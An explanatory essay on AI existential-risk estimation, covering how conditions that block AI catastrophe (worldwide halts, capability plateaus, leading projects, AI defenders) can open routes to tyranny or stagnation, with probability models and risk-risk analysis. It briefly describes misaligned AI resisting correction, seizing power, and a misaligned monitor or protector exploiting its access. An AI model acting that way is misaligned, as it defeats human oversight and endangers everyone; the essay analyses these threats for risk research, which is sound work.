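# AI risk defeaters that create catastrophe risks of their own, and how to score them

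## How one condition could block every AI catastrophe, and cause another

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Nobody knows how large the risk is. Many scenarios depend on capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Researchers also disagree about how the disaster would happen, so they consider several distinct causal paths, or *routes*, from advanced AI to catastrophe.

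Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns five routes to it. In the best known, people lose control of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, after it becomes powerful enough to resist correction. The second is misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a working system to cause enormous harm, for instance by designing a bioweapon. AI could also start or worsen a war between great powers, or help a few people seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by the humans who control the most capable AI as a danger alongside takeover by the AI itself. The slowest route is a gradual loss of human influence, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another until they cannot realistically take them back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow path, in which many smaller AI-caused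 disruptions weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse.

### Why more routes mean more risk

The *disjunctive argument* holds that catastrophe is likely because any one of several routes is enough to cause it. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two ways of estimating the risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith modelled the risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold, so his estimate can't exceed the probability of any one of them. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, modelled the danger as a set of conditions, any one of which is enough, so his estimate must be at least as high as the probability of the most likely condition.

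The total chance of catastrophe includes every future in which the likeliest route ends in catastrophe, plus any in which only other routes do. Suppose each of five routes has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If all five end in catastrophe in exactly the same futures, the total is 5%, and if no two ever do so in the same future, it is 25%. So the strength of the argument depends on how much the routes overlap.

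*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a contest entry from May 2023, provides an example with real estimates. It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work humans do, would arrive by 2070. It put the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control at 5.7% and through everything else at 6.0%, for a total of 11.7%. The two figures can be added only because the entry assigned each mixed case to a single category. For example, it counted a misaligned AI that degrades public reasoning and so helps start a nuclear war as loss of control. The inputs were single best guesses and are more than three years old. They are useful for illustrating how the less discussed routes can together pose about as much risk as loss of control, but should not be used as a current forecast.

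If the disjunctive argument is right, safety requires every route to catastrophe to stay closed. Five independent safeguards that each work 95% of the time will all work only 77% of the time. Even successful alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would not close every route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that not everything depends on alignment, because a perfectly obedient system can still serve a would-be dictator, and some decisions must be made before any trustworthy superintelligence exists to help with them.

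The argument is weak where it calls the five routes "independent", because they all need some of the same things, above all that somebody builds sufficiently capable systems and that nobody stops the dangerous uses in time. A *common-mode defeater* (or just "defeater") is one condition that, if it held, would block every route at once. The name comes from the engineering term "common-mode failure", a single fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. In the classic case, which the design researcher Don Norman describes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), one accident destroyed the part of a DC-10 airliner's fuselage that held all three of its redundant hydraulic lines.

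### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether a defeater makes the world safer depends on which outcomes count as catastrophes. If only extinction counts, a worldwide police state that prevents it scores as a complete success.

The standard definitions are wider than that. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development, and follows a similar definition by Toby Ord. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people could stay alive and even prosper. *Catastrophe* therefore covers extinction and any future in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become, such as endless tyranny or permanent stagnation. These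 outcomes may differ in severity.

An estimate can easily fall back on the narrower notion even when its definition is broader. The 2023 contest entry explicitly counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as existential. But its calculation multiplies a 38% chance that the world's population falls by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100 by a 46% chance that AI causes such a disaster, both from Metaculus forecasts. It then divides the product by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines. This leaves out a tyranny that takes over without killing a tenth of humanity, though the entry's definition includes it. Several defeaters risk causing that kind of catastrophe, so an estimate based on deaths would make them look safer than they are.

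Critics can also make almost any policy look catastrophic if they are allowed to assert that its bad effects last forever. Anyone who claims permanence should argue for it separately. Sienicki and Sienicki set the right standard for that argument, which is that evidence for one step on a path does not support the whole path. This standard applies to claims about an eternal dictatorship as much as to claims about a rogue AI.

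### Five candidates and the routes they may open

An *opened route* is a route to catastrophe that exists, or becomes more likely, because a defeater holds or because somebody tried to bring the defeater about. Five conditions are plausible candidates for a common-mode defeater, and each has at least one opened route.

- Under worldwide coordination, nearly all governments agree on which AI systems anyone may build or use, and they enforce the agreement. That would end the race that tempts developers and armies to cut corners. Enforcement on such a scale may need surveillance that reaches everywhere, and people who captured the enforcing body could turn it into a tyranny with no free state left outside to resist.
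- Restrictions on development need fewer signatories. One country or an alliance forbids or limits the training of systems beyond some level of capability, and if the limit binds everyone who matters, no route gets the system it requires. If it binds only some, the work may move to less careful developers elsewhere, or speed up as rivals see a chance to overtake.
- A plateau in capabilities requires nobody's consent: progress stalls, for technical or economic reasons, short of the level at which AI becomes a danger to everyone. The route it may open is permanent stagnation, in which humanity keeps its other hazards and never acquires the means to deal with them.
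- In stabilization by a leading project, one company or state gets so far ahead, with AI that it controls, that it can stop everyone else from building or using dangerous systems. Whatever values the project holds at that moment may become permanent, its mistakes included.
- AI-enabled defence leaves development running and relies on protective systems that stay ahead of attackers, for example by repairing software or spotting new pathogens early. The protectors would themselves be very capable AI with wide access to infrastructure, so a misaligned protector, or an ambitious owner, would start from a strong position.

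None of the five is certain to block every catastrophe. If AI progress plateaued at a high level, for example, criminals would still have every system built before it stopped. A catastrophe that happens by one of the original routes even though the defeater holds is a *leak*, and the score should include leaks too.

Seizure of power appears twice in this scheme, as an original route to catastrophe and as one that coordination or a leading project might open. A coup by the staff of an AI company and a coup by the staff of a world inspectorate have different causes, and a measure that prevents the first can make the second easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A leading project strong enough to stabilize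 the world would need something close to the opposite.

### A safety part that caused a meltdown

None of this is unique to AI. Fermi 1, a reactor at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan, used liquid sodium as its coolant. During its design and construction, engineers worried that if the sodium stopped flowing and the core melted, the molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. They therefore fitted a cone to spread the fuel out, and covered the cone with plates of zirconium, which withstands more heat than steel. They added the zirconium in 1959, according to Touran (2022).

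Two of the plates came loose, and the flow of sodium carried one up against the underside of the core. According to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), the plate cut off about 97% of the coolant to two fuel assemblies. On October 5, 1966, operators were slowly raising the power when radiation alarms sounded, and they shut the reactor down. Both assemblies had partly melted. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi* (Tashimo, 1970) gives the power at the time as 31 megawatts of heat; other accounts put it at 15% to 50% of full power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account, *Fermi*, reports no abnormal release to the environment and a restart three years and nine months later, so *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) is wrong that the accident disabled the reactor for good.

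Engineers later concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident the plates were meant to protect against, could not happen. The plates therefore removed no risk and added a real one of the kind they were meant to prevent. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, blames the design review, where asking what would happen if a plate broke loose could have prevented the meltdown. There were also warnings, as sodium was leaving some assemblies 20 to 25% hotter than others in June 1966 and 40 to 47% hotter in August. The staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved fuel around to test the idea.

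The analogy with AI is limited because Fermi 1 could be repaired. The engineers removed the remaining plates, added an instrument to detect malfunctions and restarted the reactor. If a defeater led to permanent tyranny, there would be no second attempt, so anyone who proposes a defeater has to ask the "what if" question beforehand.

Not every safety measure makes things worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that safety devices add complexity and so make accidents in complex systems more likely. Dulac and colleagues accept his point about backup devices but reply that engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design. A plateau in AI progress may still open a route to catastrophe, even though it adds no apparatus. Their reply therefore doesn't settle whether defeaters that keep dangerous AI from existing are safer than those that build a large apparatus to contain it.

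### When more guards mean less security

Fermi 1 was a mechanical failure, but protective institutions are made up of people, who react to protection. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

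He gave three reasons. Guards are not independent, because each new recruit could be an accomplice of the terrorists, and a single insider can defeat the rest. Guards also shirk when they expect colleagues to be watching. And people who feel protected take more risks, as Norman illustrates with drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. Geoff Forden, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2009), retells a case from an earlier book of Sagan's that shows how hard such a dependence can be to notice. The United States kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a sudden silence from the base meant a broken line or a Soviet strike. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, the backup itself would have produced the signs of an attack.

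Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan had warned about adding guards but had not advised against it. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule against insiders, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run. Bunn then reworked Sagan's illustrative model of shirking. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every member's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. If each additional guard instead multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85, the force's overall effectiveness peaks much higher than in Sagan's version, declines later and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. No public data showed which curve was right.

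Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Shared failures, such as the insider, made the system backfire, and shirking made them worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. For AI defeaters, a sound account of how protection could cause harm may likewise be consistent with either a large net benefit or a net loss, and telling which requires comparing the sizes of the benefits and harms.

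Anyone who proposes a defeater should therefore list the routes to catastrophe it might open, including those that a failed attempt would open. They should estimate how likely each route is to end in catastrophe and say how uncertain the estimates are. They should then weigh the result against the risk that the defeater removes, which takes some simple algebra and a judgment about how bad tyranny or stagnation is compared with extinction. Finally, they should compare the defeater with its alternatives and with having no defeater.

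## Adding a defeater's own risks to the probability estimate

The simplest way to include a defeater in an estimate of AI risk is to assume that nothing goes wrong if it holds. Let p be the probability that it holds, and r the risk of catastrophe without it. The naive estimate of the total risk is then

(1 − p)r

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.4, that comes to 20%. (The inputs here and in the later worked examples are illustrations, not forecasts.)

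Two things can still go wrong while the defeater holds. There may be a leak, with probability l. If there is no leak, an opened route may end in catastrophe, with probability h. The risk while the defeater holds is therefore l + (1 − l)h, where the factor (1 − l) appears because h applies only to futures without a leak. If l = 0.05 and h = 0.1, 5% of these futures leak and a tenth of the other 95% end in catastrophe by an opened route, which makes 14.5%. The full estimate is

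(1 − p)r + p[l + (1 − l)h]

or 20% plus half of 14.5%, which is 27.25%. Leaks account for 2.5 of the extra 7.25 percentage points and opened routes for 4.75.

The correction matters more to people who are confident in the defeater. At p = 0.9, the naive estimate is only 4%, but the full one is about 17%. Someone certain that the defeater will hold still faces a 14.5% risk, which depends entirely on l and h, the terms that the naive estimate leaves out. Both formulas count every catastrophe as equally bad, so they don't yet show whether a defeater that replaces a risk of extinction with a risk of tyranny is an improvement.

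### Estimating the risk and deciding what to do

In the example, the risk is 14.5% with the defeater and 40% without it, so anyone who could have the defeater without giving anything up should take it. The estimate rose from 20% to 27.25% because the naive estimate exaggerated how safe the defeater makes the world, so the rise is not an argument against the defeater.

An estimate of total risk already includes guesses about what people will do. Somebody deciding whether to pursue a defeater needs to compare the risk if they try with the risk if they don't. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw this distinction in a footnote to *AI Survival Stories*, where they suggest that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than the overall probability.

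Nobody can simply choose that a defeater holds. They can only attempt it, with a probability s of success and a risk f of catastrophe after a failed attempt. The risk of trying is

s[l + (1 − l)h] + (1 − s)f

and trying makes the world safer only if this is lower than r.

In the two formulas, r refers to the risk in slightly different sets of futures. In the estimate, it is the risk in all futures where the defeater does not hold, including those where somebody tried to bring it about and failed. In the decision, it is the risk if nobody tries, including futures where the defeater arrives anyway, for instance because AI progress stalls for technical reasons.

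The r used in the decision must also include the risk of tyranny and lock-in without the defeater. A small group could use AI to seize power even if there were no inspectorate. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, add that rapid automation might cause enough unemployment to produce an authoritarian backlash. Suppose r is 30%, including 6 points from tyranny and lock-in. An analyst who forgets those points will put r at 24% and reject an attempt with a total risk of 29%, even though it would lower the risk by one point. The opposite mistake, counting tyranny in r but not in h, makes the defeater look safer than it is.

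### Why a failed attempt can decide the matter

If s = 0.3 and r = 0.30, with l and h as before, success would cut the risk from 30% to 14.5%. But success happens only 30% of the time, so most of the risk of trying comes from failure. The risk of trying is 28.9% if f is 0.35, slightly better than not trying, and 30.3% if f is 0.37, slightly worse. The break-even value of f is about 0.366.

So a difference of two percentage points in f reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate f that precisely. An error of one point in f shifts the result by 0.7 points, while the same error in h shifts it by less than 0.3. People who argue only about whether a successful world inspectorate would turn tyrannical may therefore be arguing about the smaller part of the risk. With these inputs, if f exceeds about 43%, a defeater would not be worth attempting even if its success removed all risk.

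f is easier to think about as a difference from r, which is how much risk a failed attempt adds compared with not trying. Rearranging the comparison shows that an attempt is worth making if failure adds less than s/(1 − s) times the risk that success would remove. Here success would remove 15.5 points, so failure could add up to 0.3/0.7 of that, or 6.6 points. If the chance of success were 50%, failure could add up to 15.5 points. If it were 10%, failure could add only 1.7, so an attempt that is unlikely to succeed is worth making only if failure would add almost no risk.

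*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) describes one way a failed defeater could do damage. A serious accident pushes humanity towards a ban, and funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly through systems that improve themselves. By then people understand it less well, and their methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks the retreat after major accidents may have delayed safer reactors and left older ones running. He also suggests that a powerful AI might learn that humanity had tried to prevent its existence and conclude that humanity was a threat. This second scenario is much more speculative because it requires an AI with particular motives, while the first requires only that safety research stay halted for longer than AI progress does.

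Sterri and Skjelbred worry about what happens when a ban on deploying AI ends. If research continues during the ban, investors can wait while unreleased systems become more capable. When governments lift the ban, those systems all arrive at once, without the gradual real-world testing they would otherwise have had.

Sterri and Skjelbred point out that even a temporary ban buys time for work on alignment and control, which is a reason f might be lower than r. Whether anyone uses that time depends on the ban. A labour movement might accept alignment research while opposing more capable systems, or it might stigmatize both. A failed ban could therefore leave the world safer or more dangerous than no ban, and anyone who proposes one should say what would happen to safety research while it lasts.

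### A model with four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, approach the total risk from the other end. Most estimates start from stories about how AI destroys humanity. Theirs starts from four stories about how humanity survives:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
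- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat each story as a layer of safety, so that humanity survives if any one layer works. The first two stories closely resemble two of the five candidate defeaters, the capability plateau and the restrictions on development.

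They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying each layer's chance of failing, given that all the earlier layers have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives if any toss lands heads and tosses the next coin only after tails. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

The table gives the original estimates for five imaginary people. The last column shows the risk recalculated on the assumption that 10% of the futures counted as survival end in a catastrophe the defeater made possible. If D is the original risk of destruction, the new total is D + 0.1(1 − D).

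| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | With 10% opened risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 10.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 15.6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 29.4% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 53.1% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 69.0% |

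Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because the strong optimist's confidence in every layer is hard to justify. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance to keep the risk down to 5%.

Two of their figures need correcting. The strong optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's, not 6,561 times as they write. The 6,561 is how many times greater the pessimist's chance of destruction is than the optimist's. And for someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, the lower end of the risk is about 32%, not 24%, and the upper end is about 81%.

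The opened risk barely changes the pessimist's total, but it multiplies the strong optimist's by about a thousand. It also reduces the ratio of the moderate optimist's risk to the strong optimist's from 625 to about 1.6. Better layers can't bring the total below 10% while a tenth of the cases in which humanity survives still end in catastrophe. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the case against the alignment layer is weak, since nation states also have conflicting goals and seek power without destroying humanity. Suppose he persuades the moderate optimist to raise that layer's chance of success from 50% to 90%. The risk of destruction falls from 6.25% to 1.25%, but the total with opened risks falls from 15.6% to 11.1%.

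Applying a flat 10% to every defeater is crude. The moderate optimist expects a technical plateau to save humanity in 50% of futures, a ban in 25%, alignment in 12.5% and oversight in 6.25%. If only the ban carried a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 8.75% rather than 15.6%. For the strong optimist, nine of the ten added percentage points come from the technical plateau, so their estimate depends almost entirely on how dangerous permanent stagnation would be.

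### What the model counts as survival

Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. They count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and AI dominating people so completely that they can no longer make meaningful choices. A future in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom counts as survival.

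So does a human dictatorship that bans AI. One of the paper's routes to a ban is that the people in charge see AI as a threat to their position and forbid it to entrench their authority. The most radical ban in the paper would outlaw artificial computation, for example by prohibiting programming languages. Under the wider definition of catastrophe, the dictatorship could count as permanent tyranny and the computation ban could count as permanent stagnation. The 10% in the recalculation therefore changes what the model measures and does not expose a mistake in it. The paper explicitly lets readers substitute their own definitions.

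The definition also matters to a dispute about whether the model's estimates are too high. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, argues that the model gives only an upper bound, because humanity might survive in ways that nobody has listed. For example, many powerful AI systems might hold one another in check without human oversight. Estimates built from scenarios of destruction give only a lower bound, since they miss unlisted disasters. Dung recommends using both methods, partly because if the lower bound came out above the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

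In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are happy to add a fifth survival story involving many AI systems. They doubt that the overestimate is large, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive. Grossi shows why its size is hard to know. One extra layer for unknown stories, with a 50% chance of working, would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If that layer contained four separate stories at 50% each, the risk would be 0.39%, and nobody has a good basis for choosing between those numbers.

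But the estimate is an upper bound only for destruction in the paper's sense. If tyranny and stagnation also count as catastrophes, it can be far too low, as the strong optimist's row shows. The true probability is lower if there are unlisted ways to survive and higher if defeaters open new routes to catastrophe, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

Another critic, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, wants to count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. She also doubts that reaching one layer ends the danger. On the gradual path that Kasirzadeh describes, systems already in wide use could cause a collapse after progress stalled, which would be a leak.

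Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, AI would not have reached a technical plateau by their definition, because it was powerful enough to cause extinction. That keeps the model consistent, but it makes a technical plateau much less likely, because AI progress has to stop early enough that no system could destroy humanity, even slowly.

They concede that their definition leaves out lasting low welfare, as well as a nuclear war that the AI race causes before anyone builds powerful AI. They suspect that lasting low welfare is unlikely, because an AI that took resources from people until they were barely surviving would have little reason to stop there. They also find it hard to see how humans in control of AI could end up so badly off, unless control itself used vast resources. This reasoning is unconvincing because it treats humanity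 as a single party. A few people who controlled AI could leave everyone else poor and powerless, and several defeaters might help them do it.

### Counting each catastrophe once

The formulas give the right total only if they count each future once. Many errors begin with the definition of success. Suppose a ban lasts for thirty years and then collapses, and powerful AI causes a catastrophe. An analyst can call this a failed ban, which belongs in r or f, or a successful ban with a leak, which belongs in l. Either definition is fine if the analyst uses it consistently. In the four-layer model, a ban works only if it saves humanity, so leaks already count as failures. Someone who took the moderate optimist's 50% for a ban and then added a 5% leak would count some of the same disasters twice.

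The routes to catastrophe that a defeater opens can also overlap. Suppose there is a 6% chance that somebody captures a world inspectorate and a 6% chance that bad values become permanent, and that in 4% of futures a single coup does both. The combined risk is 8%, not 12%. Dung's general method for stories of destruction is to make each one conditional on the earlier ones not having happened, then add them up. Here the first route contributes 6%. The second has about a 2.1% chance in the remaining 94% of futures, which adds 2 points. The order of the routes changes how much each seems to contribute but not the total.

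Some cases could be either a leak or an opened route. For example, a misaligned AI might seize power through the monitoring system that governments built to stop such AIs. A reasonable rule is to call this a leak if the AI would probably have seized power without the monitoring system, and an opened route otherwise.

Shared causes are harder to spot than overlapping outcomes. Grossi observes that the best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be other AI that is already aligned. If alignment has failed, that tool is unavailable. If half the chance of successful oversight depends on it, the moderate optimist should give oversight a 25% chance of success rather than 50% once alignment has failed, which raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%. If a third of the chance depends on aligned AI, a third on a successful ban and a third on neither,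 the risk is 10.4%. The equal shares are arbitrary, as they rest on the controversial principle that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when one has no information to separate them. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct, but the estimate for oversight has to assume that the other layers have failed.

The same problem can affect p and r. Worldwide coordination is more likely when the great powers get along, and AI is probably less dangerous then even without coordination. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or tense. In a calm world, the defeater holds 80% of the time, and the risk without it is 20%. In a tense world, it holds 20% of the time, and the risk without it is 60%. The averages are still p = 0.5 and r = 0.4, but most futures without the defeater are tense, so the risk in those futures is 52%. The full estimate should be 33.25%, not 27.25%.

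This shared cause makes the defeater look better than it is to someone deciding whether to pursue it. The risk is 14.5% in futures with the defeater and 52% in futures without it, which suggests that the defeater removes 37.5 points. Bringing it about in every future, calm or tense, would lower the average risk from 40% to 14.5%, a reduction of 25.5 points, and the other 12 points come from the calm.

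## Finding the catastrophe routes a defeater opens

The values of h, the risk from routes the defeater opens, and f, the risk after a failed attempt, depend on a list of the ways a defeater could lead to catastrophe. Any route missing from the list is counted as zero risk. *Risk-risk analysis*, the study of measures that reduce one risk and increase another, helps draw up the list.

The standard work is *Risk versus Risk* (1995), edited by Graham and Wiener. It uses *target risk* for the danger a measure is meant to reduce and *countervailing risk* for any danger the measure creates or increases. A route that a defeater opens is a countervailing risk that could end in catastrophe.

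Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the example of airbags. By 1997, driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 American lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A smarter design might kill fewer children and save more adults, an improvement Wiener calls "risk-superior".

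Tumney's review *Risk versus risk* lists the book's nine case studies, including oestrogen therapy and lead recycling, and the four types of countervailing risk they illustrate. The types differ in whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| Type | Kind of risk | People at risk | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A country installs an AI to catch misaligned systems, and that AI turns out to be misaligned. |
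| Substitution | Different | Same | Inspectors protect a population from dangerous AI and then rule it as dictators. |
| Transfer | Same | Different | A rich country bans risky experiments, and developers move them to a poorer country, whose residents now face the accidents. |
| Transformation | Different | Different | An alliance keeps powerful AI to itself to protect its citizens from bioterrorism, and uses it to dominate everybody else. |

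If the accident could kill everyone, there is no difference between transfer and offset, because moving the experiment abroad doesn't change who is in danger. "Different people" can also mean later generations. For example, a halt in AI development might protect everyone alive today but leave their descendants under a tyranny.

These types help describe routes that are already known. Wiener's explanation of why people overlook countervailing risks is more useful for finding new routes. He cites a study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, in which medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of stays. In 72.3% of those cases, no doctor had made an error. Wiener thinks the main cause is that parts of a hospital don't share information, and that government agencies have the same problem when one agency's measure causes harm in another's area. AI policy could repeat this if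 experts on misalignment design a halt and leave the risk of tyranny to political scientists. An analyst who looks only for malice or error would therefore miss many routes.

An analyst can also find too many routes, and each one is only a hypothesis until evidence supports it. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, thinks that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without any conspicuous shift in risk. Wiener warns that his examples show how widespread the problem is but don't prove each case. For workers who remove asbestos, for instance, the countervailing risk is only the job's extra danger compared with the work they would otherwise do.

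### Saying exactly what the defeater is

"The world coordinates to halt dangerous AI" is too vague to analyse. A usable description includes who enforces the halt, with what powers, over whom and for how long.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to build it in advance and eventually use it for a worldwide Halt. Their paper is a research agenda with about 400 questions, so it reasonably leaves much of the design undecided. Those undecided choices determine which routes to catastrophe the Halt would open.

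They suggest, for example, that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control the switch. If the US government controlled it alone, a single coup could give control to the wrong people. If the Security Council controlled it, any of the five permanent members could veto its use. That would make the switch harder to abuse, but also harder to use against a dangerous project run by one of the five. A coalition would have to deal with countries that never joined.

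The powers might also grow. At first, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres of specialized chips. As algorithms improve, dangerous systems need less computing power, so inspectors may have to monitor more machines. Barnett and Scher ask what enforcement would look like if consumer hardware were enough. They also consider restricting the publication of important algorithms and checking that experts are not doing forbidden research. A description of the Halt's first year could therefore make it look much less intrusive than it would later become.

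Barnett and Scher say the Halt should last as long as necessary, whether that is "years, decades, or centuries". Suppose the chance that somebody captures the enforcing body is 0.1% a year. The risk is then about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century, and 26% over three centuries. People who disagree about whether a halt is too dangerous may be imagining halts of different lengths.

The risk also depends on when the defeater begins. Wiener notes that the sickest patients are more fragile and may need riskier treatment. Similarly, a halt that governments improvise during an AI emergency is likely to have worse safeguards than one they planned beforehand. This is a reason to build the Off Switch early, even for people who hope never to use it.

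### Five questions about a defeater

Once the description is specific enough, five questions should turn up most of the opened routes. The Halt serves as the example here.

1. What if somebody captures its powers? Take each power in turn and ask what an aspiring dictator could do with it. A register of chips would be of limited use, but the power to shut down any data centre would give its holder control over much of the economy. Barnett and Scher want monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether somebody is breaking the rules. If that worked, it would be risk-superior in Wiener's sense, because it would preserve the protection and leave less for a captor to exploit.

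2. What if it removes the rivals that would correct its errors? This can happen even if everyone in charge is honest. Suppose the enforcing body mistakenly forbids a safe kind of AI that humanity badly needs. If no country remains outside the system, nobody can demonstrate the mistake by trying the alternative.

3. Who takes up the activity it stops? *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI regulation tends to push risk towards unregulated areas and less visible developers. Harm then appears to fall because it has moved to where regulators aren't looking. Whipple gives an example from pesticides, where the leading alternatives to a chemical called EDB may have been no safer, and scientists had studied them less. People who compare a well-known danger with an unfamiliar substitute should not treat the lack of evidence against the substitute as evidence of safety.

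4. Which protections or benefits disappear with the activity? Wiener suggests that banning asbestos to prevent cancer might cost lives on the road, because it was an ideal lining for brakes. A halt might similarly prevent AI systems from helping to stop a pandemic. Wiener distinguishes such side effects from the cost of a measure, since a treatment can harm patients even if it is free. The income lost through a halt is a reason against it, but it belongs on this list only if the loss itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

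5. What if it ends suddenly, or the attempt fails? During a long halt, better algorithms could make existing hardware powerful enough for dangerous work. Countries could then start racing as soon as enforcement collapsed. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to succeed at a forbidden activity once it started. A short breakout time means that a brief political crisis could undo decades of restraint.

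The analyst should ask all five questions again after every change to the design, because closing one route can widen another. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling the supply chain for AI chips as a way to lengthen breakout time. That would make a sudden end to the Halt less dangerous but also take away more of the technology's benefits.

Wiener recommends analysing countervailing risks until the burden of further analysis outweighs the harm from the errors it would prevent, and rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects". A long analysis is justified when an error could be permanent, but the target risk continues in the meantime, so delay can also be an error.

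### A worked case: nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth. But the explosives would be the same devices as nuclear weapons, so keeping them ready for asteroids could make nuclear war more likely. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) asks whether such a programme would increase or reduce the total risk.

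He considers how much nuclear explosives would add to the other ways of deflecting an asteroid. If people also use the non-nuclear methods, they may need explosives only for the largest asteroids and the most imminent collisions. Such collisions would be extremely destructive but very rare. He also considers how a deflection programme might affect nuclear disarmament and the violent use of nuclear weapons. The programme makes the world safer if it reduces the risk from asteroids by more than it increases the risk from conflict.

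Baum could not calculate the difference. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, he says that asteroid risk may be the best quantified of all global catastrophic risks, although the effects of a large impact on people remain uncertain. The risk of conflict is much harder to quantify. Even the direction of the effect is unclear, because nuclear weapons make major wars more destructive but may also deter countries from starting them. The paper therefore reaches no definite conclusion. Baum thinks nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk, but he has low confidence in that judgment.

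A very small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the programme's benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance this century of a catastrophic collision that only nuclear explosives could prevent is one in a million, and that the programme would have a 90% chance of preventing it. The programme would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of an equally severe nuclear war by one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of war that precisely.

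The comparison may be easier for AI, at least for people who think the target risk is large. Doubling the opened risk from 10% to 20% would not change the decision in the earlier example, where the target risk was 40%. Someone who puts the target risk at one in a thousand has Baum's problem, because an error too small to notice could reverse the result.

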